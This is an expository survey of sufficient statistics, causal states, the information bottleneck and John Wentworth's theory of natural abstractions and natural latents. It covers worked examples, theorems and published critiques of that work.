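### A memory that no window can replace

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use the even process as an example. It produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in runs of even length. After an even number of ones since the last zero, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number, it must be 1.

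The process has two causal states, "even so far" and "odd so far". From the even state, it moves to the odd state with probability 1/2 at each step, and it always returns on the next step. It therefore spends half as much time in the odd state as in the even one, which gives probabilities of 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. The entropy of this distribution is 0.918 bits, so an agent needs only that much memory.

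No fixed window of recent symbols can always predict as well. An agent that remembers the last ten symbols stores 7.6 bits, more than eight times as much. A zero anywhere in the window is enough to determine whether the current run of ones is even or odd, but about 3% of the time all ten symbols are ones. The run could then have started at the edge of the window or anywhere before it, so the agent has the same odds as it would with no observations, 2 to 1 in favour of "even". It would give the next symbol a probability of 2/3 of being a one, when the right answer is either 1/2 or 1. A longer window makes this rarer but never rules it out.

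An agent that has just started watching is in the same position until it sees its first zero. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies causal states to chains of magnetic spins, distinguishes *recurrent* states, which a process keeps returning to, from *transient* states, which it passes through once. In the even process, the agent needs two transient states, because its odds for "even" are 2 to 1 after an even number of ones and 1 to 1 after an odd number.

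Prediction can require more memory than the amount of information the past and future share. Barnett and Crutchfield compare the even process with one that never produces two zeros in a row and is otherwise a fair coin. Like the even process, this second process has two causal states, with probabilities 2/3 (the last symbol was a one) and 1/3 (it was a zero), so it also needs 0.918 bits of memory. But its past and future share only 0.25 bits, whereas in the even process they share the full 0.918. We can apply the theorem of James and colleagues about reducing both signals at once, and reduce the past to its last symbol and the future to its first. Each of these takes 0.918 bits, and they have 0.25 bits in common. As with the two noisy microphones, no smaller variable computed from the past contains just the shared part.

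Some new information doesn't need to be remembered, either. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) splits the new information in each symbol into a part that helps predict later symbols and a part that doesn't. The even process and the process without double zeros both produce 0.67 bits of new information per symbol. All of it helps with prediction in the even process, but 0.46 bits of it don't in the process without double zeros.

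### Why most processes need infinitely many states

The even process is an easy example because a single zero completely reveals its hidden state. A harder example is a machine with two internal states, A and B. In A, it always produces a one, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either produces a one and stays or produces a zero and returns to A, also with equal probability. An observer sees only the zeros and ones.

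After a zero, the machine is certainly in A. After n further ones, it may have moved to B at any of n moments, or not at all. These n + 1 possibilities are equally likely, so the machine is in B with probability n/(n+1), and the next symbol is a zero with probability

n / (2(n+1)).

That gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each run length gives a different prediction and so needs its own causal state. The machine has two internal states and 1 bit of entropy, but its ideal predictor has infinitely many states and 2.71 bits of entropy.

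In this example a zero at least returns the observer to certainty. In general no symbol does. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, study *hidden Markov processes*, in which an unseen machine with finitely many states moves at random and emits symbols. The observer holds a set of probabilities for the machine's current state and updates it by Bayes' rule after each symbol. Typically the updates keep producing new sets of probabilities, so that exact prediction requires an uncountable infinity of them, and the entropy of the causal states is infinite. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore measure how fast the required memory grows as the observer tracks these probabilities more precisely. They mention earthquakes and the semantics of natural language among the phenomena where such processes appear. (Since 2024, researchers have looked for sets of probabilities like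 these inside the networks that run language models.)

Most of this precision barely improves prediction. If the observer of the two-state machine above treats all runs of five or more ones as the same, only six states remain, and its predictions get worse by about 0.00005 bits per symbol. Exact sufficiency doesn't allow even this small loss. It guarantees that two agents share the same summary, but that summary is too large for any real agent to use.

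### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed to trade size against prediction openly. Let X be the data, Y the target and T a summary computed from X, possibly with some randomness. The method chooses the rule p(t|x) for producing the summary so as to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term measures how much information the summary retains about the data, and the second measures how much it provides about the target. The agent will keep up to β more bits about the data to gain one more bit about the target, where β is a positive number.

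For finite data, most distributions have an exact minimal sufficient statistic, but it isn't short. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives a common but inaccurate reason for the method, which is that most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best rule satisfies three equations together:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · 2^(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)))

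p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, the sums run over x, and Z makes the probabilities for each x add up to one. By the top equation, a piece of data is likely to get a label if the label is common and if its prediction for Y is close to the data's own prediction. The bottom equation makes a label's prediction the average over the data that receive it. Each equation needs the results of the others, so in practice one starts from a guess and goes round them until nothing changes.

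This procedure does not always reach the best summary. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that the equations also have suboptimal solutions. Two agents with the same data, target and β could therefore settle on different summaries if they start from different guesses.

The data x enter the top equation only through their prediction p(y|x), so two pieces of data with the same prediction get the same label probabilities at every β. A bottleneck summary is therefore always the minimal sufficient statistic with some of its classes blurred together. As β grows, the blurring disappears. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, noted that the method should recover the causal states in the limit, and *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) proved it for the case where x is the past and y is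 the future. The small penalty on size has to stay in place as β grows, because without it every sufficient summary would be optimal, including the complete record.

At the other end, when β is 1 or less, the best summary is blank, as Shamir, Sabato and Tishby explain in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*. A summary can't contain more information about the target than it retains about the data, so its information about the target, weighted by β, never outweighs the information it retains about the data.

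### Three tosses through a bottleneck

The bag with the 80% coin and the 20% coin shows what happens in between. The data are three tosses, the target is which coin someone drew, and each coin is equally likely. Solving the equations gives these summaries:

| β | What the best summary records | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Which side came up more often, with deliberate errors | 0.63 | 0.38 |
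| 5 | Which side came up more often, almost without error | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 30 | Number of heads, almost without error | 1.97 | 0.59 |

At β = 2, the summary gives the wrong majority side 4% of the time when all three tosses match and 12% of the time when they split two to one. The agent makes these errors even though it knows which side came up more often. They help only because the method measures size by mutual information, which noise reduces. An agent that stores many such summaries together can use less than one bit for each on average, but one that stores a single summary still needs a whole bit. At β = 30, the summary again gives the number of heads, apart from a 0.7% chance of treating three heads as two or no heads as one.

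Agents with different values of β can therefore keep different summaries of the same data for the same purpose. The agent with β = 30 can work out nearly everything that the agent with β = 5 has recorded, but not the other way round. They disagree less than they might because the summary changes unevenly with β. It stays practically the same between β = 5 and β = 9, so any two agents in that range would agree to remember "which side won". If real data have wide ranges like this, agents need only roughly similar trade-offs to share a summary, but the theory doesn't guarantee such ranges.

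Shalizi and Crutchfield called both the linear trade-off and the value of β *ad hoc* choices. They recommended the bottleneck for practical compression, and causal states for describing the structure of a natural process. That advice is hard to follow for a theory of concepts, because the output of the two-state machine has infinitely many causal states, nearly all of them negligible.

Short summaries save memory and can also be evaluated from fewer examples. An agent rarely knows the true probabilities of X and Y and has to estimate them from examples. Shamir and colleagues proved that, for a summary fixed in advance, the likely error in the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) depends mainly on the number of labels, and not at all on the number of possible data. So an agent can judge a three-label summary of photographs from far fewer examples than it would need to learn the probabilities of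 the photographs. If the agent also uses the examples to choose the summary, the simplest bound they proved on the error grows with the number of possible data.

### Different targets

A difference in targets can make two agents' summaries differ much more than a difference in β can. Tishby and colleagues use the example of recorded speech, where the relevant variable might be the words or the identity of the speaker. Suppose each recording is of one of four people saying one of four words, all sixteen combinations are equally likely, and both the word and the speaker can always be identified from the recording. An agent that wants the word can reduce the recording to 2 bits without losing any information about its target, and so can an agent that wants the speaker. The mutual information between the two summaries is zero, whatever the value of β.

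Agents that all want to predict the future may want to predict different parts of it. Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, point out that the target can be a coarse description of the future instead of the whole future. A farmer who only needs to know whether it will rain this week can group together pasts that a pilot must distinguish.

An agent that acts may need a different summary. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) replaces the probabilities of Y given that one observes X = x with the probabilities of Y given that somebody sets X to x. When prediction is weighted heavily enough, the method groups values of X that have the same effect on Y. Different barometer readings are worth distinguishing for someone predicting rain, but they all belong to one class for someone deciding whether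 to push the needle, since pushing it doesn't change the weather.

The proposal about natural concepts therefore needs a reason why different minds would end up with similar targets. Agents could share the target of predicting everything, as causal states do, but that target requires the largest summary.

### Do deep networks compress?

The most ambitious claim for the bottleneck was that neural networks learn such summaries without being explicitly trained to. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, which is a statistic of the input. One can therefore plot every layer as a point in what *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the information plane, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other.

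In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby followed these points while they trained small networks on an artificial task with 4,096 possible inputs. The layers gained information about the correct labels in a short early phase, then lost information about the inputs over a much longer one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of the training method, which adjusts the network using a small random batch of examples at a time. They argued that the compression explains why networks do well on inputs they have not seen. If that held generally, ordinary training would push networks towards minimal sufficient statistics.

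Andrew Saxe and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in 2018 and found that it depended on the type of unit. The original networks used units whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The compression phase generally did not appear with the more common kind, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks that showed no compression could still do well on new inputs. Compression could also occur when every training step used all the examples, so random batches were not its cause.

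Much of the trouble comes from how the information is measured. If a network has no internal randomness and a layer responds at least slightly differently to every input, the layer's numbers determine the input. I(X;T) then equals the full entropy of the input throughout training, which is 12 bits in the 2017 task. To get a quantity that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 bins. As training pushed the units towards −1 and 1, more outputs fell into the outermost bins, and the measured information dropped even where the exact numbers still distinguished the inputs. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to their networks so that I(X;T) was well defined. They traced the compression they saw to inputs with the same label moving close together inside the network.

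Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues proved in 2019 that the theory itself has problems when the label is a function of the input, as it is in most labelled datasets. Suppose every photograph shows a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and is correctly labelled. A summary with 0.3 bits about the photograph can then have up to 0.3 bits about the label, and this equality holds up to 1 bit, which is enough to know the label. Because this best possible trade-off is a straight line, varying β can't single out any point between its ends. The best summary is blank when β is below 1 and is the complete label when β is above 1.

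The summaries in between are not interesting either. One of them gives the correct label at random half the time and is blank otherwise. It has 0.5 bits about the photograph and 0.5 bits about the label, which is optimal, but it is not a partial concept of a dog. Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that the layers of an accurate network cannot trade prediction against compression in the way the 2017 account suggested, because every layer must contain nearly all the information about the label.

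In the cat and dog example, the minimal sufficient statistic of a photograph for its label is the label itself. A network that compressed the photograph that far would keep nothing about fur, legs or ears in its final summary, so successful compression would not show that it had learned anything like the human concept of a cat or a dog.

Researchers are still looking for a version of the claim that holds. Charles Westphal and colleagues reported in 2025 that compression phases appear across many architectures, including those where the original measure shows none, if the bottleneck is redefined using *synergy*, the information that several features carry only in combination. This may be a better description of training, but it concerns a different quantity. The 2017 claim that ordinary training compresses networks towards minimal sufficiency has not held up as a general rule. The narrower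 observation that networks often bring inputs with the same label together has better support.

### Information that a predictor can use

Mutual information does not account for how hard the information is to extract, so it is the same for an encrypted count of heads as for a readable one. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of *usable information* that depends on what the reader is able to extract.

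The measure starts from a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest penalty for predictors in V that ignore X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

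If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

When the family of predictors is limited, usable information can be very different from mutual information. Let X be two fair coin tosses, and let Y record whether they match. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the tosses determine Y. But a logistic classifier, which adds up a weight for each toss and turns the total into a probability, can do no better than assign 50% to every pair, so the usable information is zero. If someone first computes whether the tosses match and gives the classifier the result as input, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

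Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. All the earlier work relied on the full data always being sufficient, but for a limited agent, a good summary can be better than the data it came from. This seems closer to how people use concepts, since someone who has recognised a dog can draw conclusions that would be very hard to draw directly from the light reaching the eye. Xu and colleagues also proved that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples when the family of predictors is suitably restricted, whereas mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

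Agents now have to resemble each other in predictive power as well, because a summary that is sufficient for a powerful predictor may be useless to a weaker one with the same target. The encrypted count of heads is an extreme case. A later objection to the theory of natural concepts relies on the same difference in power, using functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Yann Dubois and colleagues applied the idea to the bottleneck in the same year. Their *decodable information bottleneck* keeps as much usable information about the label as possible. It removes whatever the predictors in V could use to tell apart examples with the same label, instead of reducing I(X;T). A predictor uses such differences when it memorises its training examples instead of learning a rule. If no predictor in V can tell one picture of a dog from another, any that classifies the training pictures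 of dogs correctly must also classify new ones correctly. Dubois and colleagues proved that, with an ideal representation of this kind, any predictor in V that does as well as possible on the training examples also does as well as possible on new ones. Their proof assumes that the label is a function of the input, which is the case where the original bottleneck fails.

The representation is ideal for only one target. Once linear classifiers can't detect any difference between dogs, an agent limited to linear classifiers can no longer tell a terrier from a greyhound.

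## 2020 to 2023: sufficient statistics as a theory of natural concepts

Agents with different targets can keep entirely different summaries of the same data, so a theory of shared concepts needs a target that different minds have in common. In 2020 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed that this common target is whatever is far away.

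Wentworth (2020), in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the circuit that does the addition matter to almost nothing more than a few microns away. The voltages affect what appears on the screen only through the numbers that go into the circuit and come out of it. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat every other star as a point mass.

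*Public Static* starts with a looser definition, in which the target can be any list of questions. Wentworth found this too permissive, because anything would count as a good summary of anything else for the questions it happened to answer. Distance narrows the choice of questions, because far-apart things affect each other only through many things in between, each of which adds noise. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, illustrates this with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise wipes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. The same would be true for most other goals the mouse might have.

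The definition also applies to many parts of the world at once. If X₁, …, X_k are all far from each other and each has a summary fᵢ(Xᵢ), then

P(X₁, …, X_k | f₁(X₁), …, f_k(X_k)) = P(X₁ | f₁(X₁)) · … · P(X_k | f_k(X_k)).

For example, the exact voltages in two distant parts of a chip are independent once you know which wires carry a 0 and which carry a 1.

Wentworth used the posterior as the smallest summary, which is a minimal sufficient statistic for distant observations just as it is for a parameter. Here the posterior is the probability distribution of everything far away, given X.

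"Smallest" here refers to the number of distinctions, not the space needed to write down the posterior. Listing the joint probabilities for 100 patches of wood in a chair, with ten possible states each, would take 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. Wentworth searched for a more compact form in much of his later work.

### Why a regulator would store the posterior

A *regulator* is anything that controls a system, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". If that were true, any capable agent would contain a model of its surroundings. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argued that the 1970 paper proves much less than its title states. Conant and Ashby assumed that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. They showed that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary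 randomness, always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that output the state unchanged could count as a "model" in this sense.

Wentworth first considered a regulator that sees only some data X about the state S. If two data sets give the same posterior for S, the regulator faces the same decision in both cases, so a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) restates this result by saying that the regulator's output is a function of the posterior. But a regulator can behave as if it had computed a posterior without containing one.

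To close this gap, Wentworth added a limited memory and a second round of data. The regulator sees X, stores a memory M, and loses access to X. It then learns which of many games it is playing, and acts. Its payoff depends on the state S, its action and the game. Because memory is limited, M should contain as little information as possible without making any decision worse.

Suppose an agent sees three tosses of a coin from the bag with the 80% coin and the 20% coin, stores a memory, and only then learns which bet is on offer. The bet wins 1 point if the 80% coin was in play and loses L points otherwise, so the agent should accept when the odds for that coin are better than L to 1. Three, two, one and no heads give odds of 64, 4, 1/4 and 1/64. If L is always 10, the agent only needs to remember whether all three tosses were heads. If L could be 10, 1 or 1/10, any two head counts require different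 decisions on at least one bet, so the agent has to remember the number of heads, which is the minimal sufficient statistic.

The general proof has the same two halves. If two data sets give different posteriors, and the best action differs in at least one possible game, the regulator needs a different memory for each. If they give the same posterior, the best action is the same in every game, so separate memories would waste space. The memory therefore sorts the data into the same classes as the posterior. Blackwell's theorem covers every possible decision problem, but three bets were enough here. An agent with a modest range of possible goals may therefore need the same summary as an agent that could face any goal.

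A later post, *Natural Abstraction* (2023), combined this argument with Blackwell's theorem and clarified the sense in which the memory "is" the posterior. The memory might hold only an arbitrary label, such as "2". The probabilities show up in how the rest of the regulator uses that label, so someone inspecting the memory alone might not recognise them.

The post also shows what can go wrong when the memory is too small for the whole posterior. For example, suppose a card has one of three colours and one of four shapes, with all twelve combinations equally likely. After seeing the card, an agent can earn 1 point by naming its colour or 1.1 points by naming its shape. It does best to store the colour if its memory has three states, and the shape if it has four. These two summaries have no mutual information, although the agents have the same goal and nearly the same amount of memory.

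The regulator argument is probably the best reason in this line of work to expect that agents with different goals will keep the same information. However, it takes the system S as given and applies only to agents that have the resources to represent the whole posterior.

### Short summaries in a sparse network

The theorem of Darmois, Koopman and Pitman gives the conditions under which a short exact summary can exist, but it assumes independent draws from one distribution. The parts of a physical system rarely meet these assumptions, and Wentworth (2021) weakened both in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*.

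Consider first continuous variables that are independent given θ but have different distributions, as when physicists estimate one constant from many kinds of experiment. If D numbers are sufficient for θ, then

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp[w(θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)] · ∏ P(xᵢ | θ₀) · ∏ₑ P(xₑ | θ).

Here w(θ) and each gᵢ are lists of at most D numbers, θ₀ is a fixed reference value, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum and the first product cover the ordinary variables, which depend on θ only through the exponential. The last product covers the *exceptions*, which are at most D variables that can depend on θ in any way.

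Exceptions arise because a summary can copy a few variables. Suppose 998 normal readings with a known spread and two Cauchy readings all have the same unknown centre. Three numbers are sufficient: the two Cauchy readings and the sum of the normal readings.

The proof starts from the posterior, which any sufficient summary determines. Dividing the posterior by its value at θ₀, taking logarithms and removing the prior leaves a sum with one term per variable, each a curve over θ. Since only D numbers carry any change in this sum, the slopes of the terms with respect to their variables span at most D dimensions, whatever the data are. We choose data for which the slopes span as many dimensions as possible, and hold fixed a set of at most D variables whose slopes span them. As the other variables change, their slopes must stay within the same space, so their terms are combinations of at most D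 fixed curves, which is the exponential form. The argument doesn't limit the terms of the variables held fixed in this way, so those variables are the exceptions.

The converse is slightly weaker. If a distribution has this form, a sufficient summary may need up to 2D numbers, rather than D, to hold D totals and the values of D exceptions. The difference hardly matters when D is small and there are thousands of variables.

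Wentworth then allowed the variables to influence each other directly, as long as each one has only a few neighbours in the network. Each of the D original exceptions can now make the variables in its *Markov blanket* exceptions too. A variable's Markov blanket consists of the variables that feed into it, the variables it feeds into (its children), and the children's other inputs. The children of the blanket's variables can also be exceptions. If no blanket has more than k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions.

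As an illustration, Wentworth uses a network of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and an output that goes to two other gates. A gate's blanket then has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 members, so there are fewer than 36D exceptions. With a million variables connected this sparsely and a summary of ten numbers, fewer than 360 could escape the exponential form. (The gates only show how few connections a computation needs, since the theorem itself covers continuous variables.)

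A commenter pointed out that the theorem, like the classical one, also requires that the range of possible data not change with θ, and Wentworth agreed. When another reader objected that one number can encode many, he answered that the proof assumes smoothness. A third asked about summaries that grow slowly, like the logarithm of the amount of data. Wentworth replied that the theorem applies at any sample size where the summary has fewer numbers than the data. This mostly rules out one of Diaconis's two ways around the classical theorem.

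Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly have the exponential form. But the theorem assumes a short exact summary without showing that one exists in the world. He also expected nearly sufficient summaries to imply distributions of nearly exponential form, but gave no bound. That step needs care, because one number is nearly sufficient for the centre of 1,000 Cauchy measurements, yet the Cauchy family resembles an exponential family only over a narrow range of centres.

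### The telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) compared the physical world to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line until little of it survives. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through successive layers of air, M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

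The mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ can't rise as n grows, because later layers learn about the start only from earlier ones. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit. Close to the limit, each step loses almost nothing, and neighbouring layers give nearly the same posterior for the start:

P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁).

If a step loses no information at all, the two posteriors are equal with probability 1. Some quantity computed from one layer then always equals a quantity computed from the next, so it is a common variable in Gács and Körner's sense. Wentworth calls such an equality a *deterministic constraint*. For example, the energy and the number of molecules in a sealed box of gas are the same at every moment, so they still help with long-range prediction after collisions have scrambled everything else.

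Even moderate noise removes information quickly. Suppose the original message is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player passes it on with a 10% chance of error. Then 0.53 bits of information about the original remain after one step, 0.08 after five, and 0.008 after ten.

Information can survive through many noisy copies as well as through an exact one, an important exception that Wentworth calls "the big loophole". Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 millimetre per cut. No string is an exact copy of another, but the average lengths of successive generations get closer together because the errors cancel over more and more strings. After very many generations, the average still gives the original length to within about 1 millimetre. A single line of copies would be off by about 10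 millimetres after 100 steps.

The theorem does not limit how long the surviving summary can be. If computers pass a photograph along without errors, the mutual information never falls, and the summary at every stage is the whole photograph. A commenter on the post reduced the theorem to two statements, that the posterior is enough for predicting the start and that uncertainty about the start eventually stops growing. The commenter also noted that the theorem concerns what distant layers reveal about one fixed start. A concept is supposed to work in the other direction, summarising something nearby to predict many distant things.

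### Redundant information

Each way of dividing the world into layers can give a different summary. To get one summary for a whole system, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) uses the fact that widely relevant information tends to exist in many copies. For instance, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to determine how fast the whole gear turns.

The method repeatedly discards one variable at random and draws a new value for it from its probabilities given all the others. If it discards a patch of the gear, the remaining patches still determine the speed, so the new patch will turn at that speed too, but the exact vibrations of the old patch's atoms are lost. Information counts as redundant if it survives many rounds of this resampling.

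In a finite system, even small errors eventually destroy all information about the starting values. Suppose the variables are a coin toss and a written record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Each redraw has a 10% chance of switching the value, so after 100 redraws almost no information about the original toss remains. The loss is much slower when there are many noisy copies. If a stick's length has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre, redrawing the length and then all the measurements 100 times shifts the length by about 0.14 millimetres. Wentworth therefore let the number of variables go to infinity, and left the details of taking the limits to a future mathematician.

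Wentworth argued that this redundant information includes everything preserved under the telephone theorem, whatever layers one chooses. He concluded that one of the main claims about natural concepts was "basically proven". The claim is that the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. In the same passage, he noted that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Chan and colleagues objected that the claim is precisely about the summary's size. Wentworth later agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited". Physics had led him to expect few exact constraints, but he had not proved this.

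Chan and colleagues think that short summaries at a distance exist, but that the evidence comes from examples rather than the theorems. They were also concerned that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had tried some smaller, unpublished experiments. His attempt to compute natural concepts in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, basically failed. He reported more success with a local version of the method inside a network that generates images.

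### The failed proof of exponential form

In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth tried to connect these results. He conjectured that once one knows the relevant concepts H, the detailed state X of a system usually has the distribution

P(X | H) = (1/Z(H)) · P(X) · exp[λ(H) · Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ)].

Each fᵢ depends only on one variable and the few that directly influence it. In the gas example, the sum would be the total energy and λ would depend on the temperature. Such a distribution has *maximum entropy*, meaning it is as close to the prior P(X) as possible while certain averages stay fixed. If the conjecture were true, finding a concept would mean finding a few sums, which is much easier than computing a posterior over everything far away.

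Wentworth offered two partial arguments, one of which follows the chain of layers. Each step averages posteriors from the previous layer, which tends to increase their entropy, while some averages stay the same. One might expect the entropy to eventually reach the maximum those averages allow. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy. Entropy can keep rising and still level off below the maximum, and the argument does not explain why the conserved quantities would be sums of local terms.

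The second argument applies the generalised theorem to redundant information. It requires the surviving information to be short and the system to keep its sparse network structure after many rounds of redrawing. Wentworth had sketched a proof of the latter, but in 2023 he told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong, and he put an 80% chance on the exponential-form statement being false. The theory therefore lost its best reason to think that natural concepts take this simple form. The error did not affect the generalised theorem, which the reviewers proved formally, apart from a few regularity conditions.

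### Which variables?

Definitions based on redundancy or distance require someone to divide the world into variables first. Chan and colleagues showed how much this choice matters with an example of two particles that are either both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability and a small independent normal error in each position. If we describe the particles by their positions, we can infer from one roughly where the other is, and the two variables share almost exactly 1 bit. We can also describe the same particles by their centre and the distance vector between them, as physicists often do. The distance vector depends only on the errors and gives no information about the centre, so the mutual information is zero.

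Wentworth replied that physics already provides a preferred division, because direct interactions are local. An agent's senses don't mix the states of five distant places, so its variables shouldn't either. Changing how one describes each place separately doesn't change the information that places share. A physicist in the discussion added that research on the branches of the quantum wavefunction has the same problem and also relies on spatial location to solve it.

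One reviewer was not convinced, and pointed out that a centre of mass with distances from it is a reasonable description of many particles. Many small local changes of description can also add up to one that mixes distant places. Locality seems a good answer for gears and trees, which occupy a definite region, but it is less clear how it helps with concepts like "it is nighttime" or "illegal", which a commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gave as examples of useful parts of a model that have no location.

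### Codes, distances and separate concepts

Wentworth largely accepted the other objections. One is that information can be present but unusable, as with the encrypted count of heads. Chan and colleagues give the example of a *one-way permutation*, which scrambles data without losing any of it and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They argued that the hope for alignment depends on agents' concepts being easy to translate, and that a theory purely about information can't express how easy a translation is. Wentworth agreed completely and said that representation had been his main subject for the past month.

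The reviewers also doubted that limits at infinity describe everyday concepts. A gear's speed matters to somebody a few feet away but not to somebody in another galaxy, so at a great enough distance, information about the speed is lost along with information about the vibrations of the atoms. To include the gear's speed as a concept, the theory would have to specify a middle range of distances. The reviewers suggested looking for plateaus, where removing more data barely changes the remaining information about a target. Wentworth agreed with this too, and admitted that finite systems were harder than he had expected.

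Finally, the theorems describe all the redundant information in a system together, without dividing it into separate concepts. Suppose both the speed and the temperature of a gear are redundant. Their sum and difference, in some choice of units, contain the same information as the original pair. Since a minimal sufficient statistic is unique only up to relabelling, minimality gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. An AI could keep the same information about the gear that people keep and still have no variable for its temperature.

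## 2023 to 2026: when one agent's concept is a function of another's

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell restarted the work with a handful of observed variables instead of infinite systems, and explicitly allowed for error. They called the variables they were looking for *natural latents*. They were addressing an older problem, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal parts. Wentworth and Lorell asked under what conditions Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, if she knows only that his model makes the same predictions as hers and explains them somehow.

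### The translation theorem

The agents watch two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. They agree on the boundary between the observables and on their joint probabilities. (Covering agents whose predictions differ would take a further theory.) Alice explains the observables with a latent variable A, and Bob uses another, B. Both latents must satisfy *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.

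A latent satisfies *redundancy* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. For example, the colour of a bicycle is more or less redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever B is, exactly when A is a natural latent.

Suppose first that A is redundant, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are also equal. If A could still be either red or blue, then by independence f₁(X₁) would sometimes be red while f₂(X₂) was blue, which contradicts their being equal. Each value of B therefore leaves only one possible value of A, so A is a function of B.

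Suppose instead that A is a function of B for every B that Bob might use. Bob might use X₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. So A must be a function of X₁. Bob could just as well use X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂, and A is therefore redundant.

This second half depends on Bob's freedom to choose a silly explanation. If Alice knew that Bob preferred short ones, a weaker condition might be enough for her, and Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only for the case without further constraints. The first half never uses the fact that A satisfies mediation, so any redundant variable is a function of any mediating one. A natural latent is therefore both the smallest variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ and the largest that each of them determines. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents,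 each latent is a function of the other.

Real observables rarely determine anything exactly, so the approximate version matters more. For two observables it is

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

The left side is Alice's remaining uncertainty about her own concept if she knows only Bob's. To derive the bound, suppose she also learns X₁. This removes I(A;X₁ | B) of her uncertainty and leaves at most H(A | X₁). The amount removed is at most the information X₁ contains about A and X₂ together, given B. That information is at most I(X₁;X₂ | B) plus the uncertainty about A that remains once B and X₂ are known, which is at most H(A | X₂).

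The two noisy bits that disagree 1% of the time have no exact natural latent, and their Gács–Körner common information is zero. But if Alice uses her own bit as the latent, it satisfies mediation, X₁ determines it exactly, and X₂ determines it to within 0.081 bits. Any explanation Bob might use therefore also determines Alice's latent to within 0.081 bits. If the bits disagree 10% of the time, this bound rises to 0.47 bits, nearly half of a one-bit concept.

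### Two sufficient statistics that coincide

An exact natural latent is a minimal sufficient statistic twice over. If Λ is a natural latent for X₁ and X₂, X₁ determines Λ, and by mediation X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. In symbols,

P(X₂ | X₁) = P(X₂ | Λ),

so Λ is a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂. It is also minimal, because two different values of Λ never occur with the same value of X₂ and so never give the same predictions. The same argument with the observables exchanged makes Λ the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ for X₁.

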